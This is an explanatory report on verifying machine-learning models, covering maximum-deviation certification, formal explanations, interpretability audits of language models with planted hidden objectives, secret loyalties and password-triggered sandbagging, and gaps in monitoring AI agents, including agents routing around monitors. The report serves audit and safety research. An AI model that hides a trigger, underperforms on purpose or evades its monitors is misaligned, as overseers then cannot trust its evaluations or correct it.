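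Here f is the model being examined, f₀ is the reference, and D measures the gap between their outputs. C is the certification set, which should contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely. Wei and colleagues give the example of a severely hypothermic patient with a body temperature of 27°C. The reference could be a scoring system that doctors have used for decades, a small decision tree that engineers have checked, or the version of a medical device that a regulator has approved.

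Suppose a hospital's model predicts the risk of death from body temperature alone, and the certification set runs from 25 to 42°C. The model predicts a risk of 0.05 below 30°C and 0.30 at 30°C and above. The trusted reference predicts 0.90 below 35°C and 0.30 at 35°C and above.

| Body temperature | Model | Reference | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25°C to just under 30°C | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 30°C to just under 35°C | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
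| 35°C to 42°C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The maximum deviation is 0.85, and it occurs below 30°C, where the model predicts that a dying patient is safe. An ordinary test might not include anyone that cold, but the deviation can still be calculated from the rules of the two models.

### Which models allow an exact answer

The calculation in this example is exact because both models are decision trees. A tree divides all possible inputs into regions, called leaves, and gives the same prediction throughout each leaf. The gap between two trees is therefore constant wherever a leaf of one overlaps a leaf of the other. A program pairs each leaf of the model with each leaf of the reference, discards pairs that do not overlap within the certification set, and calculates one gap for each remaining pair. Two trees with 50 leaves each have at most 2,500 overlapping pairs, so the program can check them all.

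Additive models also allow an exact answer. Within one leaf of a reference tree, the tree's prediction is constant, so the largest gap occurs where the additive model's total is highest or lowest. Each score depends on one feature, so the program can find the highest score for each feature separately and add them up, then do the same for the lowest. With ten features and 100 possible values for each, that takes 1,000 evaluations per leaf instead of 100 billion billion. The shortcut fails when a score depends on two features, so Wei and colleagues excluded such scores from the additive models they tested.

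A tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines the predictions of many trees. The program must choose one leaf from every tree so that all the chosen leaves overlap. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are about 10^90 combinations. Wei and colleagues therefore stop the search after two hours and report two bounds on the true maximum gap. The lower bound is the largest gap found so far. For the upper bound, the program uses the most extreme compatible leaf from each tree it has not yet reached. Those leaves might not overlap each other, so the true maximum could be smaller than this bound.

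With only black-box access, the best an investigator can do is try inputs, look more closely where the gap is large, and hope that it is no larger elsewhere. Any guarantee depends on how abruptly the gap can change between inputs. Even if it changes smoothly, Wei and colleagues' general formula implies that for ten features, halving the guaranteed error takes about 4,000 times as many queries. A model with a hidden trigger would not be smooth, so the guarantee would not apply.

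### The mortgage study

Wei and colleagues tested the method on American mortgage applications from 2018, nearly 93% of which lenders had approved. The reference model was a decision tree with eight leaves, which the researchers assumed experts had judged safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on approvals and on denials, was 70.9%, while additive models reached 72.3%. The tree had an AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random approved application above a random denied one) of 0.750, and the best additive models had an AUC of 0.800.

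The researchers took an additive model with nearly the best scores and searched for its largest disagreements with the tree. The applicants it rated much more favourably than the tree did had debt payments above 52% of their income, so the tree gave them a low chance of approval. But they had all requested preapproval, an early assessment by the lender, which the additive model treated as strong evidence for approval. Wei and colleagues suggest that an expert might prefer the tree's prediction and continue to reject such risky applicants.

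The largest disagreements in the other direction all fell within one leaf, where the tree gave every applicant a 65.2% chance of approval. Among the test applicants, the largest was for someone who earned $77,000 and wanted to borrow 95% of the price of a $415,000 home. When the researchers also allowed inputs close to those of any test applicant, the largest was for someone who earned at most $28,500 and wanted to borrow the full price of a $120,000 home. The additive model gave this applicant a much lower chance of approval than the tree did, probably rightly.

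The method also found a suspicious pattern in a model that predicts high incomes from census records. It kept returning people with capital losses between $1,598 and $1,759. The model's graph dips sharply in that range, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. The method required only a reference model to find this, whereas Blattner and colleagues' targeted summaries would have required somebody to suspect capital losses beforehand.

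How much the search adds to ordinary testing depends on the model. The largest gap grew for additive models and logistic regression when the certification set extended beyond the mortgage test data. It stayed the same for decision trees, so the test data already included an applicant in the worst pair of leaves.

Readable models let an investigator find out how bad their worst case is, but the results do not suggest that they behave less extremely. On the census data, some logistic regressions differed from the reference by more than 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 2.26 million loans from the company Lending Club, logistic regression had much larger deviations than additive models. In a logistic regression, a feature's effect on the score keeps growing in a straight line, so an applicant with a $100 income and enormous debts receives an extreme score. In an additive model, the effect can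 level off. For random forests, which are not readable, the upper bound on the deviation fell or stayed about the same as the researchers added trees.

### What the calculation can miss

A large deviation can be an improvement, as with the low-income mortgage applicant, so Wei and colleagues treat it as a reason to investigate and warn against simply choosing the model with the smallest deviation. An expert has to decide which model is right, which may be hard for an input that nobody has ever seen.

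The worst input may also be impossible. The search on the census data produced combinations such as a woman recorded as a husband, because the certification set allowed every pairing of sex and family role. In the loan data, income, debt and monthly payments should obey fixed formulas, which the most extreme combinations may violate. Excluding impossible inputs takes work, and excluding too many inputs may hide a real danger. Unlikely but possible inputs have to stay in, because the search is meant to find them.

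A faulty reference is a more serious problem, because a model doesn't deviate from the reference where both make the same mistake. The pneumonia researchers could have chosen their logistic regression as the trusted reference for the neural networks. Both were trained on the same patients, so both would probably have predicted that asthma lowers risk, and the search would have missed the error. A firm could also deliberately choose a reference that hides its model's faults. A regulator could reduce both risks by using several references, including one based on medical or financial knowledge instead of the same data.

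The exact calculations also require white-box access to both models, and they do not work for neural networks. Wei and colleagues explain that existing methods for proving facts about networks examine one network at a time, usually for inputs very close to a known example. A surrogate could in principle fill this gap. If it never differed from the network by more than 0.05 or from the reference by more than 0.20, the network could never differ from the reference by more than 0.25. But the surrogate would have to stay that close to the network at every input in the certification set, and the researchers know of no explanation method that guarantees this.

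No trusted simple model can answer every question a large language model might be asked, so the two can't be compared on all questions. Wei and colleagues suggest limiting the comparison to situations with a clear rule. For example, nobody can write a complete set of rules for driving, but a car with an obstacle in front of it should stop or turn.

### Formal explanations

Another line of research proves facts about a single model's decisions. A formal (or "abductive") explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the model's decision, whatever values the other features take within stated limits. Unlike an anchor, it has no exceptions within those limits, even among untested inputs.

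To find one, a program starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. As *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) describes, the program removes a feature only if the model must still give the same answer. The lender from the previous section approves anyone whose 3 × income score + 4 × savings score exceeds 25, with scores assumed to run from 0 to 10. If an applicant scores 10 on income and 5 on savings, the program can remove savings, because income alone contributes 30. It can't then remove income, so the explanation is "income score of 10". No value of savings or postcode can change the decision for such applicants, which rules out a hidden trigger in either feature for them.

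For neural networks, each test can take an impractically long time. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the underlying problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper's method finds an explanation for a smaller, simplified network, then gradually restores the detail until the explanation is also minimal for the original network.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) give up exactness for speed. Their program uses upper and lower limits on the network's output that are easy to calculate. If the decision is the same everywhere between those limits, the network's decision can't change. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the limits may be too loose. The program can also show in one step that many features can't change the decision. It has to calculate their combined effect, because two features that are harmless alone may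 change the decision together. With this method, they produced the first explanations of their kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard set of small photographs.

These guarantees typically cover only small changes to one known image, so they don't apply to very different inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues note that on complex images, even networks trained to resist small changes may be provably safe only when a few pixels vary. *Slice and Explain* (2026) points out that one decision can have several valid formal explanations, so a firm could pick the most flattering one.

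A formal explanation may also guarantee the wrong output. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) observes that for boosted trees, the usual guarantee covers the predicted class but not the model's confidence. If a bank labels borrowers "safe" when their predicted risk is below 50%, the guarantee still holds when that risk rises from 5% to 49%. A bank that uses the predicted risk to set interest rates or capital reserves could therefore lose heavily while the label stays the same.

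### What readable models cost in accuracy

The case for readable models is easier to make if they predict as well as opaque ones. Caruana and colleagues compared several methods by AUC on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of records about patients who return to hospital within 30 days:

| | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
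| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost, an opaque boosted model | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model matched or beat the opaque ones on both tasks. Readable models lagged much further behind in the 1990s, when a neural network scored 0.86 on one pneumonia dataset and logistic regression scored 0.77. Improvements in readable methods have since removed much of that gap for records with meaningful features. Rudin reports a similar experience predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, where methods differed by at most 1% and being able to read the models helped researchers correct the data.

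Other evidence is less favourable to simple models. Blattner and colleagues found that a five-variable credit model predicted noticeably worse than complex ones. Rudin accepts that deep learning greatly improved image recognition, although she argues that researchers can make some image models more readable without losing accuracy. Readable models also take more computing and expert time to build, but she considers this a smaller burden than the consequences of using a flawed model in high-stakes work.

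Making a model more accurate can also make it harder to read. The hospital-return model has 4,456 terms. A doctor who spent one minute on each would need about 74 hours to look at them all, and Caruana and colleagues examined only the top six for each of three patients. They suggest several ways to sort a long list of terms. A safety regulator should ask for terms to be sorted by the largest effect each can have on any patient, because that would put a rare danger near the top, whereas sorting by contribution to overall accuracy would put it near the bottom.

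Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also offers a weaker rule that would require firms introducing an opaque model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Both rules rely on average performance, so neither directly limits the worst case. But the weaker rule would make firms build a readable model for comparison. Once experts had checked that model, a regulator could search for the opaque model's largest deviation from it.

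## Does looking inside a neural network reveal failures that tests have not triggered?

No program can yet calculate the largest error a large neural network could make, so investigators who want more than test results have to examine its weights and activations. In audits of language models with planted behaviours, this sometimes helped expose a behaviour that ordinary questions had missed, but the best methods used only the models' text. Like tests, most tools for examining a network's internals depend on the inputs somebody chooses, so they can miss a mechanism that none of those inputs activates.

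### The dispute over access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than a system's inputs and outputs. Black-box auditors, who see only those, can't try every possible input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and they tend to miss hidden triggers and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). They also can't examine parts of the system separately, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers and the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper adds that black-box explanations are often unreliable and that black-box results give little help with repairs.

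Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, answered each point in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on her blog mathbabe. She collects all the historical records she can and checks how the system treated real people, rather than guessing at inputs. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find the faulty part. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, she doesn't mind how it reaches its decisions. She calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and thinks auditors who also repair systems have a conflict of interest.

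The two sides have different systems and harms in mind. O'Neil describes algorithms that have already made many decisions about people, and harm that falls on a whole group, such as Black patients, and so leaves a pattern in the records. Casper and colleagues also want to audit systems before their release, when no records exist, and to find failures unlike anything in a normal test set. O'Neil's method would not reveal a failure that has not yet harmed anybody. Her scepticism is still a fair challenge to internal tools, which are worth using only if they lead auditors to harms that testing would miss.

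Some benefits of white-box access do not depend on explaining the model. With the weights, an auditor can calculate how a small change to each part of an input would alter the output, and use this to guide the search for inputs that cause harmful results. This works well for images but is harder for text, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount. An auditor can also alter the model's activations directly, which may produce a failure without anyone finding a sentence that triggers it, although there might be no real sentence that produces those activations. Finally, an auditor can train the model a little further, which can bring back harmful abilities that the developer tried to remove.

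Casper and colleagues also argue that, while tests can prove that a failure exists, understanding a model's computations could provide evidence that one does not. They give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of sample answers. It would not be proof, since a better classifier might still succeed.

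Developers worry that outside auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditors' analyses on the developer's computers, or bringing auditors into secure rooms on site, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. A regulator can insist on such access only where the law allows it, as European law may.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Every layer updates these lists in two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called a multilayer perceptron transforms each token's list separately. The main tools for looking inside a model work with these numbers.

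A probe is a simple classifier that reads the list. If h is the list at one layer, a linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b,

where w gives each number a weight and b is a constant. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects texts in which the model deceives and others in which it is honest. The researcher records h for each text, then fits w and b so that the score is positive for deception and negative for honesty. A probe therefore needs labelled examples of the failure, or of something similar. If the real failure differs from those examples, nobody can know beforehand whether the probe will respond to it.

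A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Researchers use it because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder rewrites h as a much longer list of "features", most of them zero for any given text, and then rebuilds h from that list:

h ≈ D · φ(E · h + c) + d.

Here E produces the longer list, φ sets most of its entries to zero, and D turns the rest back into an approximation of h. The constants c and d are also learned. Training minimises the error in this approximation and penalises using many features at once. Another program then labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. A transcoder works similarly, but it approximates the multilayer perceptron's output instead of h.

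This makes sparse autoencoders attractive for finding unknown dangers, since a feature labelled "forged documents" could alert an auditor who had never thought of forgery. But their training has the same bias as an agnostic explainer. A feature that matters for one text in a million hardly affects the average rebuilding error, so training does little to produce it. Even if the autoencoder has such a feature, its label will be useless unless the texts used to label it activate it.

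A circuit is the part of a network that carries out one task. Suppose a model reads "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit for this task, a program goes through the components one at a time, replacing each one's output with a value unrelated to the sentence, such as zero or the component's output on another sentence. If the model's answers barely change, the program discards the component. The remaining components form the circuit.

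The researcher has to choose the task and supply the inputs, so they can find the circuit behind a failure only if they already have examples of it. A circuit for ordinary behaviour could still contain a suspicious step, like the default weight in the hospital program. But the circuit-finding program discards any step that doesn't affect the output for the chosen inputs.

In some kinds of model, a saboteur could in theory plant triggers that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. This result depends on standard cryptographic assumptions.

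### Audits of models with planted behaviours

To measure how much these tools help, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors who don't know about it to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. One model is a small sample, and auditors who have learned the answer can't repeat the exercise.

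Sheshadri and colleagues therefore created 56 models for an AI agent to audit. Each was a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a particular country. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using 3,000 example conversations for some models and 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour for others. They then used two methods to train the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The stricter method penalised answers that admitted to it.

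The auditing agent, based on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool. These were some of the average success rates:

| Extra tool | How it works | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
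| Text completion | The model continues plain text, outside the chat format | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling | The model writes the user's next message | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The auditor fixes the first words of the model's answer | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated tests | The agent reads about conversations from Petri, a testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters activations to make answers more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

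The figures for text completion, user sampling and prefilling come from versions in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat, so much of the improvement came from trying more inputs. The three tools also require more control over the model's text than a chat window allows, so a regulator might have to request that control.

White-box tools helped only when the researchers had taught the behaviour through documents and used the milder training against admitting it. In that case, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models taught through conversations. With the stricter training, they lowered the rate by three to four percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall on any type of model.

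However, the averages hide some large effects. In one set of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent found this behaviour through ordinary chat in one of 16 audits. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked about those subjects and succeeded in eight audits. With a tool that describes activations in ordinary language, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 audits with prefilling and 15 with text completion, neither of which used access to the model's internals.

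The planted behaviour most like a hidden trigger was unconditional praise for researchers at Anthropic, while everyone else got normal feedback. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. A likely reason is that several of those tools read the model's activations on 50 general prompts, which would not have triggered the behaviour if none mentioned Anthropic. User sampling, which makes the model write a user's message, succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 audits, depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated staff from different companies.

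That method worked because the model reproduced its training examples, so it would be less useful for a failure that did not come from such examples. Still, the result suggests that auditors searching for a trigger may learn more from the inputs a model predicts it will receive than from its activations on inputs that lack the trigger.

Sometimes a tool supplied the right clue and the agent failed to use it. One model had learned to write code that passed particular tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this to happen less with stronger agents. Their results resemble those of the earlier experiments with heat maps, in which people made poor use of evidence unless they already knew what to look for.

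*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, which Britain's AI Security Institute set in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. Such "sandbagging" could make a dangerous model look harmless. After 160 hours of work, the other team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one faulty model and wrongly flagged all three sound ones. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

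Probes for deception correctly flagged one of the faulty models, but also flagged harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the first team had planted as distractions. Training was more useful. Training on a single correct answer to a test question fully restored the performance of the faulty models, though it sometimes improved the sound ones too. A regulator could therefore use such training to remove the fault without knowing which models had it. With five models and one auditing team, the contest was too small to show how often any method would work.

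### How planted behaviours differ from natural failures

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow training alters a small, readable part of a network, whereas a natural fault may be spread more widely. They also used thousands of examples or documents to train in their planted behaviours. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery, appeared in ordinary answers, so they were not rare.

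In other ways, planted behaviours are harder to find than natural faults, most of which do not come with training to conceal them. Taylor and colleagues add that because they trained the model directly to underperform, auditors could not detect the underperformance by reading its written reasoning. A model that chose to underperform for its own reasons might reveal its plan in its reasoning, although it might also resist attempts to restore its performance.

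The comparison is weakest for failures caused by unusual inputs. A credit model that misjudges a borrower with a high income and no credit history may be applying a sensible pattern to a case it doesn't fit. No separate mechanism would then cause the failure, so an auditor looking for a suspicious feature would find nothing. The audits are better evidence about secret loyalties and sabotage than about this kind of error.

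### Circuits on their worst inputs

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how closely its output matches the full model's on average. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst, each for a different task. The tasks were to name the person receiving a gift, to complete a description of a computer program's inputs, and to finish a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to 17" with a later year.

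They measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ M(y) × ln(M(y) / C(y)),

where M(y) and C(y) are the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to the next token y, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero for a perfect match. For each task, the researchers combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 others that supplied the replacement values, which gave a million pairs.

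| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a gift | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Program description | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model is certain of the next token, a divergence of 5.15 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 1 in 170, and a divergence of 14.64 means a probability of about 1 in 2.3 million. Even the averages are poor, partly because the researchers used more varied replacement values than the original tests did.

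The gift circuit's worst failures often involved romantic items, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit may be inactive in most sentences but become important in romantic ones. Few of the eight gifts on the list were romantic, so a circuit could omit those parts and still do well on average. The circuit could do even worse on gifts that weren't on the list. The circuit for years was much more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's.

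A search over sampled inputs has the same statistical limits as any other test. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that it takes about 1,000 independent samples to put an upper limit on the 99th percentile of mismatch with 95% confidence, if the limit is allowed to be slightly too high. Putting a limit on rarer mismatches takes far more samples.

Formal standards for interpretations usually allow some mismatches between the explanation and the network. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) require each step of an explanation to match the network with a probability of at least 1 − ε over the expected inputs. They would prefer a match on every input but consider that too strict in practice. With ε at 0.1%, an explanation could be wrong on every input that triggers a one-in-a-million failure and still pass. Errors can also accumulate across steps.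 If ten steps are each wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 10%. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test sequences of steps as well as single ones.

Average fidelity may not even show which of two circuits is better. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the one with the higher fidelity score sometimes does worse on new prompts. In one set of these cases, where the researchers set the discarded components to zero, the higher-scoring circuit did about 25 percentage points worse on average.

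### Proofs about internal explanations

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proof instead of sampling. They join a network and a candidate circuit so that both receive the same input, then use a verification program to find an upper limit on the difference between their outputs. This again bounds the maximum deviation, with the circuit as the model under examination and the full network as the reference. The certification set contains every small change to a group of known images.

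The researchers tested the method on four image datasets. Circuits found by sampling stayed within the permitted difference throughout the set in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier always did and were only slightly larger. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues used small networks and acknowledge that verification programs cannot yet handle the most advanced models. Like the formal explanations of single decisions, their proofs do not cover images unlike the known ones.

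*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies similar methods to sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models. In one example, a request activates features related to growing a pathogen, but after a small change of wording, the main features describe workplace culture. An auditor who relied on the features would block the original request and allow the reworded one.

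One test measured how much a sparse autoencoder's most active features change when a sentence is reworded. It compared the top 20 features before and after the change, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either, so identical lists score 1. In the worst layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, replacing one word with a synonym lowered the score to 0.27, which corresponds to eight or nine shared features. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the score fell to 0.05, or about two shared features. Newer models did better but still lost many features. Google's Gemma 2 2B scored 0.62 after the synonym change and 0.33 after the full rewrite.

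The autoencoders may not be the only cause of the instability. Replacing a word with a dictionary synonym can change a sentence's meaning, and GPT-2 predicted a different next token after 21% of the single-word changes. If the model responds differently, its features should change too. Ladner and Althoff also warn against judging an explanation by its stability alone, because an autoencoder that always displayed the same harmless features would get a perfect score.

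Ladner and Althoff calculated how far an autoencoder's output could be from the model's real activations for any mixture of synonyms. The gap grew in later layers, where they doubt that the features can still be interpreted meaningfully. Training one GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier cut the guaranteed maximum gap by about 90%, but they could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that the feature would survive rewording. The method covers one layer at a time, so it can't yet certify an explanation of a complete model.

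### Reading every neuron

If researchers could read every part of a network, they might notice a dangerous mechanism without having an input that triggers it. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American start-up, argued that the ability to read a whole network was closer than most researchers believed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes his work on a neuron that responds to both fox faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had thought it responded to unrelated concepts. Cammarata found that it also responds to cat faces and pool tables but not to snails, and concluded that it detects pointed objects.

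In 2023, one researcher had managed to interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, he now estimates from a random sample of 500 that about 70% have one main meaning. TheZvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes a preliminary estimate of roughly 90% for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, but cautions that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that such work can guarantee a complete picture. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, he imagines a neuron for pointed objects forming part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone who checked each neuron's label separately would miss the danger. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a real mechanism might use hundreds of neurons at once. An unusual mechanism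 could also go unnoticed among the 30% of neurons without one clear meaning, which number more than 90,000.

Nanda's objection matters more for safety than for ordinary repairs. An engineer correcting a common error needs to find only the neurons that cause it, but a regulator can't rule out a catastrophe without knowing that no other combination of neurons could produce one.

### Monitoring a model in use

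Internal tools have one clear advantage when they monitor a model during real use. An auditor may never find the input that triggers a failure, but when the failure occurs, that input is present and the mechanism is active. A monitor could then detect the failure if someone has trained it to recognise the relevant activations.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Barclays researchers Tatsat and Shater (2025) applied mechanistic interpretability to trading strategies, market sentiment analysis, and the detection of bias and invented facts. They described the approach as not yet widely adopted, but expected it to become more important as banks use more language models. In October 2026 they discussed their method for monitoring AI on a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*.

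A 2026 paper with the same main title, *Beyond the Black Box*, describes how such a monitor could supervise an AI agent that uses software tools. Before the agent acts, the monitor converts the agent's activations into sparse-autoencoder features. One probe estimates whether the task needs a tool, and another estimates how risky the next action is. The system then allows the action, blocks it or sends it for review. Without the monitor, a mistake would appear only in records of the agent's actions.

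A high risk rating does not show that an action is wrong. A large payment is risky even when the customer has asked for it, so a bank would need people to review many legitimate actions. The reviewing becomes more burdensome when failures are rare. Suppose one action in a million is disastrous, and a probe catches 99% of disasters but flags 1% of harmless actions. In ten million actions, it would catch about ten disasters and raise about 100,000 false alarms. For even half of its alarms to be genuine, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate to about one in a million.

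A monitor also has to be running when the failure occurs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes what outside assessors can learn by working inside an AI company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents covered only those that ran through Claude Code, its programming tool, and missed "subagent" calls, in which one agent gives work to another. OpenAI had estimated that less than 0.1% of its traffic was unmonitored, but its monitors were not running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which its models caused an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assessors need access to a company's records and procedures as well as its models to find such gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that they also test whether an agent can route its activity around the monitors.

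## Can explanations put a number on a failure nobody has seen?

A monitor can catch a failure only as it happens. Before a model goes into use, a regulator would rather know how probable the failure is, even if no test has produced it. Researchers can estimate this probability for trained language models by sampling more efficiently than an ordinary test does or by extrapolating from near misses, but these methods explain little about the model. Another method calculates the probability from a network's weights without running any tests, but so far it is accurate only for untrained networks.

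### The problem and the hope

The Alignment Research Center calls an AI system's behaviour catastrophic if it must never occur, and asks how likely it is. Let M be the model and D a distribution of inputs, which gives every possible input a probability. Let C be a detector, a program that returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D,

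when this probability is too small to measure by sampling. A tester with a budget of a million runs will almost certainly see no failures whether the true probability is 10^−10 or 10^−20, and the rule of three gives the same upper limit for both. In ten billion uses, however, the first probability means about one catastrophe and the second almost certainly means none.

In the talk *Low probability estimation*, the center's Jacob Hilton (2025) describes a model that looks for signs of the current year in everything it reads, behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on old newspaper articles, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit, such as the name of the president. Estimating the probability that the model's behavior changes would make the testers' task easier, because they could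 fill in the president's name and other unknown details at random instead of having to write one convincing article. Perhaps one in a trillion of the resulting articles would convince the model. The testers would never find that article by sampling, but an accurate estimate would still be above zero.

The center hopes to get such estimates from an explanation of how the network works internally. For example, an investigator might see from the network's structure that the model changes its behaviour when three neurons, each checking one detail of an article, are all active. This is similar to the center's own example of 20 features that are catastrophic only in combination.

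To do this for a whole network, the center proposed describing the distribution of activations at the first layer, for instance by their averages and how they vary together. A program would then use that description to calculate the distribution at the next layer, and so on to the output. The center points out a serious flaw in this plan. Suppose a network computes some complicated yes-or-no property of the input in its first layer, computes the same property in its second, and outputs 1 if the two answers agree. They always agree, so the true probability of a 1 is 100%. But if the description of the first layer can't capture how the property depends on the input, the program treats the two answers as independent coin tosses and arrives at 50%.

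Critics compared the proposal with existing methods that prove limits on a network's output. Those limits often become too loose to be useful after a few layers. Supporters reply that a best guess doesn't have to allow for every possibility, so it need not become so vague. But it is hard to tell whether a best guess is any good, especially once developers train a model to lower it. Critics also argued that keeping track of how all the layers interact could take more computation than training the model did. The center hopes to track only the patterns that training created and treat the rest as chance, although nobody has shown how to separate the two in a large model.

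The plan also needs a reliable detector. The center suggests giving a weaker AI system that people trust extra time to examine each action and question the stronger system about it. But the stronger system might find a catastrophic action that the weaker one can never recognise, in which case the estimate would be zero. Harmless actions might also trigger the detector, and these false alarms could be more common than real catastrophes.

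The center can tolerate a detector that misses most catastrophes, because it mainly wants to distinguish a system that sometimes chooses to do harm from one that never does. If the detector recognised only one catastrophe in 1,000, the estimated probability of catastrophe would be 1,000 times too low but still higher than the estimate for a harmless system. That error would matter much more to a regulator, who needs the actual probability to decide whether a risk is acceptable.

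### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling is the main alternative, and it does require failing inputs. The investigator draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the failure common, then gives each input a weight to correct for the change. If p(x) is the probability of an input in real use and q(x) its probability in the altered distribution, the estimate from n draws is

(1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all draws that fail.

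Suppose a credit model makes a disastrous error whenever an application contains a certain combination of entries, which happens in one application in a million. The investigator generates artificial applications in which the combination occurs one time in ten. Failing applications are then 100,000 times as common as in real use, so the investigator gives each one a weight of 1/100,000. In 1,000 draws, about 100 will fail. Their weights add up to 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct failure rate of one in a million. Chance variation in the number of failures would typically change the result by about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 110 million applications to be as precise.

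However, the investigator has to know how to make the failure common. Suppose the model makes the same error for a second reason, on another one in a million applications, and the altered distribution almost never produces these applications. The true rate is then two in a million, but the 1,000 draws would very probably still give an estimate of one in a million, and the investigator could not tell from the results that it was wrong. The formula is correct on average only because a draw of the second kind would very occasionally appear, with an enormous weight.

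### Searching for failures or extrapolating to them

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods based on a network's activations. They used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight simple distributions of text, such as random Spanish words or fragments of computer code. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they picked a token, such as "tree", and estimated how often the model would rank it first as the next token.

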